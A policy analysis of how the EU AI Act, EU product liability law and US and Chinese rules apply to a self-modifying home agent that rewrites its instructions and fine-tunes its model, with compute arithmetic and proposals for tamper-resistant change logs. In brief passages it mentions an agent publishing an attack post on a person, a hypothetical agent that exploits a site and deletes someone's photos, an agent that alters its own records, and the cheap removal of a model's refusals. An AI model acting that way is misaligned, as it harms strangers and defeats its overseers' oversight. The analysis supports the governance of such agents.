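Judging agents by their conduct, and limiting what new accounts can do, still seems the better default for most purposes. Requiring an accountable owner makes more sense for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as moving large sums or publishing software that thousands of others will install automatically. Payment firms generally have to verify their customers' identities already. But if a fully local agent breaks the rules, a service can do little more than close its account and keep the records.

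## The EU AI Act applied to an agent run at home

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on companies that supply AI and on organisations that use it for sensitive purposes such as hiring. A private person who runs a self-modifying agent at home has almost no duties under the Act, even if the agent retrains its own model. If the agent harms a stranger, the victim has to find the owner and then rely mostly on older law, such as negligence.

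### The case and the current law

Suppose someone in Lyon downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and runs it at home with OpenClaw. The agent answers email, rewrites its own instructions and eventually fine-tunes the model.

The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendments did not postpone the bans on certain practices or the duties for general-purpose models, and transparency duties generally apply from August 2026. The amendments did not change the exemptions for private use and open source, or the definitions that matter most here.

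The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems both apply. A provider develops and supplies a model or system, and a deployer uses a system.

### Downloading the model

The developer of a model is its provider. Uploading the model to Hugging Face doesn't make Hugging Face the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, so a 30-billion-parameter model will usually qualify.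 A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to qualify, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out.

Developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

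The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* includes escape from human control among these risks, but Tse and colleagues left it out of their framework for open-weight models. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ operations. Most models that fit on a gaming card will therefore fall below the threshold and count as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates them individually.

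Some developers refuse to release a model in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, anyone who builds the model into a system and puts that system into service there counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. Read literally, this could include a hobbyist who ignores the licence, though the guidelines were presumably written with companies in mind.

### Running the agent

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts private individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The owner in Lyon therefore has no duty under the Act to supervise the agent, keep logs or train anyone. If the agent also sends invoices for the owner's business, the exemption no longer covers all of its work.

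The exclusion mentions only deployers. A provider can be someone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use. A hobbyist who writes a scaffold from scratch could therefore count as a provider. The consequences would be small, since a provider of an ordinary system has few duties. The main one is to design the agent so that anyone it deals with knows it's an AI.

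The owner in Lyon only installed OpenClaw, so the provider is probably the foundation behind it. The Act mostly exempts open-source systems, but not from this transparency duty or from the rules for high-risk systems.

OpenClaw could count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote them. On this reading, from December 2027 OpenClaw's foundation would have to build in event logs and a way for a person to oversee and stop the agent, which would also benefit inattentive owners at home. But the foundation could avoid the duty by clearly ruling out uses such as hiring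 in all its materials, and the May 2026 draft wouldn't bind a court even in final form.

The 2026 amendments also ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers an open-source provider if such output is foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, but only if a user can get that output without "significant technical modification". The law therefore does not hold a developer responsible for everything an owner can make a downloaded model do by retraining it.

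### When the agent edits its scaffold

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. An ordinary home agent never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the edited version with. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes the same difficulty for general-purpose systems.

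An edit can matter if it changes the agent's purpose. Suppose a family is looking for a nanny, and the agent writes itself a rule for ranking the applications that arrive by email. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use. If the owner had set this up deliberately, Article 25 could make the owner the provider of a high-risk system, and the private-use exclusion doesn't mention providers. An authority seems very unlikely to pursue a family over this, but the text doesn't rule it out.

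Responsibility is even less clear if the agent started ranking applicants on its own initiative. CERRE considers Article 25 a poor fit for systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the article assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct human roles. The assumption of fairly stable risks fits a self-modifying agent particularly badly.

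### When the agent fine-tunes the model

Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission normally expects this only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the agent fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels. That takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²³, which is roughly 185,000 times as many as the fine-tuning takes.

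An owner who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model. The last column of the table assumes that a home machine can sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is optimistic.

| | Operations | Tokens for this model | Time at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's fine-tuning | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million | 5 hours |
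| Threshold, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 185 billion | 11 years |
| Threshold, original took 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.9 trillion | 106 years |
| Threshold, systemic risk, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 19 trillion | 1,060 years |

The European Commission expects people who fine-tune models to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines measure modifications by the amount of computing used because developers can estimate it easily, and because a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. Few modifications currently reach the threshold, according to the guidelines.

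The one-third compute threshold is a poor measure for overseeing self-modification. Removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B cost under $200 of computing, and Fan and colleagues' models edited their own weights without any conventional training. But the threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards meets the test, however little computing it takes. The guidelines contain no example of this.

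The owner in Lyon wouldn't become a model provider even above the threshold, because a provider has to place the model on the market, and keeping it on a home computer doesn't do that. Uploading the new version to Hugging Face could count as placing it on the market if it was part of a commercial activity. The owner's duties as a provider would then cover only the modification, and would include summarising the data used for it, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

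Under Article 3 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), only people and organisations can be providers, so an agent can't be one. The guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights is likely to count as having modified the model. For an agent run at home, that is the owner, who may not have known that the agent was training anything.

### The same agent at a small firm

If a ten-person cleaning company runs the same agent on an office server, the private-use exclusion no longer applies. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that a company that only uses an agent is normally just a deployer, but it may count as a provider if it built the agent itself and runs it under its own name.

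If the agent only writes invoices, the difference is small. The company has to support its staff in learning about AI, but since the 2026 amendments it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Using the agent to filter job applicants is more of a problem. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider this way without developing anything.

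| What the agent does | At home | At the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Writes emails and invoices | No duties for purely private use | Support for staff's AI knowledge |
| Edits its own instructions | No new duties | None for ordinary work; possibly a new assessment if it selects staff |
| Fine-tunes its model | No new duties | The same as for editing instructions, if below one third |
| Ranks job applicants | Unclear | Provider duties from December 2027 if the firm chose this use |

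Many uses between writing invoices and ranking applicants are hard to classify. CERRE asks whether a company becomes a provider of a high-risk system if its staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. A strict reading would make many ordinary users providers too, which CERRE thinks would defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risks.

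Once the company is a high-risk provider, it needs risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment. Any unplanned edit that affects compliance requires a new assessment, and even small edits can raise the question of whether one is needed. In one of CERRE's examples, a company only changes how its hiring software weighs applicants and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. The requirement is a practical problem for a company with a self-modifying agent, which might make similar changes every day.

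The Act allows for systems that keep learning. According to recital 128, in the copy published by DATUREX, changes to such a system aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. A provider can't list every sentence an agent might write for itself, but it could specify which files the agent may change and which tests each edit must pass, then try to get those rules accepted as determining the changes in advance. Whether an authority would agree is uncertain, especially since edits that pass the tests separately can still do harm together. CERRE describes a related problem in a hospital, where a planned update to one risk-scoring system disrupts a ward alarm that nobody has changed.

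The company may also have to manage without help. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider of a system must give a new provider documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenClaw's foundation would have good reason to specify this. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A cleaning company that has downloaded a Chinese model from Hugging Face is unlikely to get the developer to sign such an agreement.

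The maximum fine for breaking most of these rules is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, and the lower figure applies to small firms. If the company had a turnover of €1 million, it would risk a fine of at most €30,000.

### Harm to a stranger

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. If a home agent exploits a flaw in a small storage site and deletes a stranger's family photographs, the stranger may have a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers the destruction of private data. The stranger would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and products already on the market by that date remain under the old rules.

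One provision of the Directive fits self-modification well. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release, so a manufacturer can't simply reply that its agent was harmless when released. The Directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

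But the victim may find no manufacturer to sue. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover OpenClaw. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a company that releases a model for free but sells hosted access to it. The owner doesn't count as a manufacturer either, because somebody who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer only by supplying it or putting it into service commercially. The cleaning company could meet that condition, and so could a shop that sold computers with the agent already installed.

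Many likely harms also fall outside the Directive. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data, but not a lost contract or a damaged reputation. Shambaugh would probably have had no claim under it for the post the matplotlib agent published about him. He could have considered a claim under defamation law or, in Europe, data protection law. Data protection law also exempts household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover publishing somebody's personal details on the open web.

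That leaves negligence, under which the victim generally has to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An owner who keeps an agent running after a complaint, as the matplotlib owner did, is in a weak position. Whether leaving OpenClaw's sandbox off is careless is less clear, because off is the default. Publicity about incidents should gradually raise the standard of care. An owner who lets an agent replace its own model will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable now that Irregular has published its retraining experiment.

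Proof is the larger obstacle, since the relevant files are on the owner's machine and the agent may have changed them. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### China and the United States

China's response to OpenClaw focused on workplaces. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to attacks and data leaks. In March the authorities restricted OpenClaw on office computers at state agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, while some local governments offered subsidies to firms that built on it. Employers can enforce rules about office computers much more easily than governments can enforce rules about private ones. China's main generative AI rules, from 2023, similarly cover services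 offered to the public and not private use.

The United States has no general federal law on running an AI agent. Federal hacking law punishes intentional access to other people's computers without permission, so it is hard to apply when the owner didn't know what the agent was doing. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips but would not cover the agents that run on them.

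State laws on frontier models mostly bind large developers. California's SB 53 applies to those who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Training the 30-billion-parameter model in the example took 1% of that threshold number of operations. New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers. Another Californian law, AB 316, is more relevant to an agent run at home. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

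### Proposals for new duties

Strict liability for owners would go further than AB 316. Several European countries already hold an animal's keeper liable for the harm it does, even without proof that the keeper was careless, and a similar rule could apply to agents. That rule would have simplified the matplotlib case, since nobody would have had to establish whether the agent or its owner wrote "Don't stand down". It would also give owners a reason to use a gate.

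The cost would fall on ordinary people who make no obvious mistake. A hobbyist could owe thousands of euros because of a flaw in free software that experts had missed, and might need insurance to experiment at all. A more moderate rule would presume negligence unless the owner could produce a dated record of the agent's changes to itself. Such a record is easy to keep and would provide the evidence that victims now lack. An owner could forge the record, but this would be harder if the software regularly stored a fingerprint of it somewhere else. Neither rule would help a victim who can't find the owner.

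A government could hardly enforce a registration requirement for self-modifying agents that people run privately. A fully local agent leaves almost no trace that an outsider can see, so checking for unregistered ones would mean inspecting homes. The requirement would also cover a very wide range of software, because any coding assistant that can write to its own settings file is capable of self-modification. The government would end up with a list of what honest owners run at home that leaves out uncooperative owners. The Act's existing requirement to register most high-risk systems is more sensible, because the users of those systems often deal openly with applicants, patients or customers.

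Limits on releasing open-weight models are easier to enforce than rules on agents run at home, because few organisations can train a strong model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. A team that size can't inspect a million households, though it can examine a handful of developers.

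A ban on open release would still be hard to justify as a way of controlling home agents. It wouldn't affect existing copies, and people in the EU could download new models from abroad. Home users can't run the largest models, so banning only those would have little effect on them or their agents. A ban on smaller models would affect home agents, but it would also take away the privacy and independence that lead people to run a model themselves. A less drastic rule would require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before release, so that they have time to find a dangerous ability while they can still withhold the weights.

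Lawmakers could also require the most widely used scaffolds to record self-modifications by default and keep the record where the agent can't edit it. There are far fewer such projects than owners, and the record would take up only some disk space on an ordinary user's machine. The duty should apply only to projects with more than a certain number of users, because volunteers might otherwise stop publishing small ones. Owners could still switch the record off, but under the moderate liability rule they would then have to prove that they had taken reasonable care.
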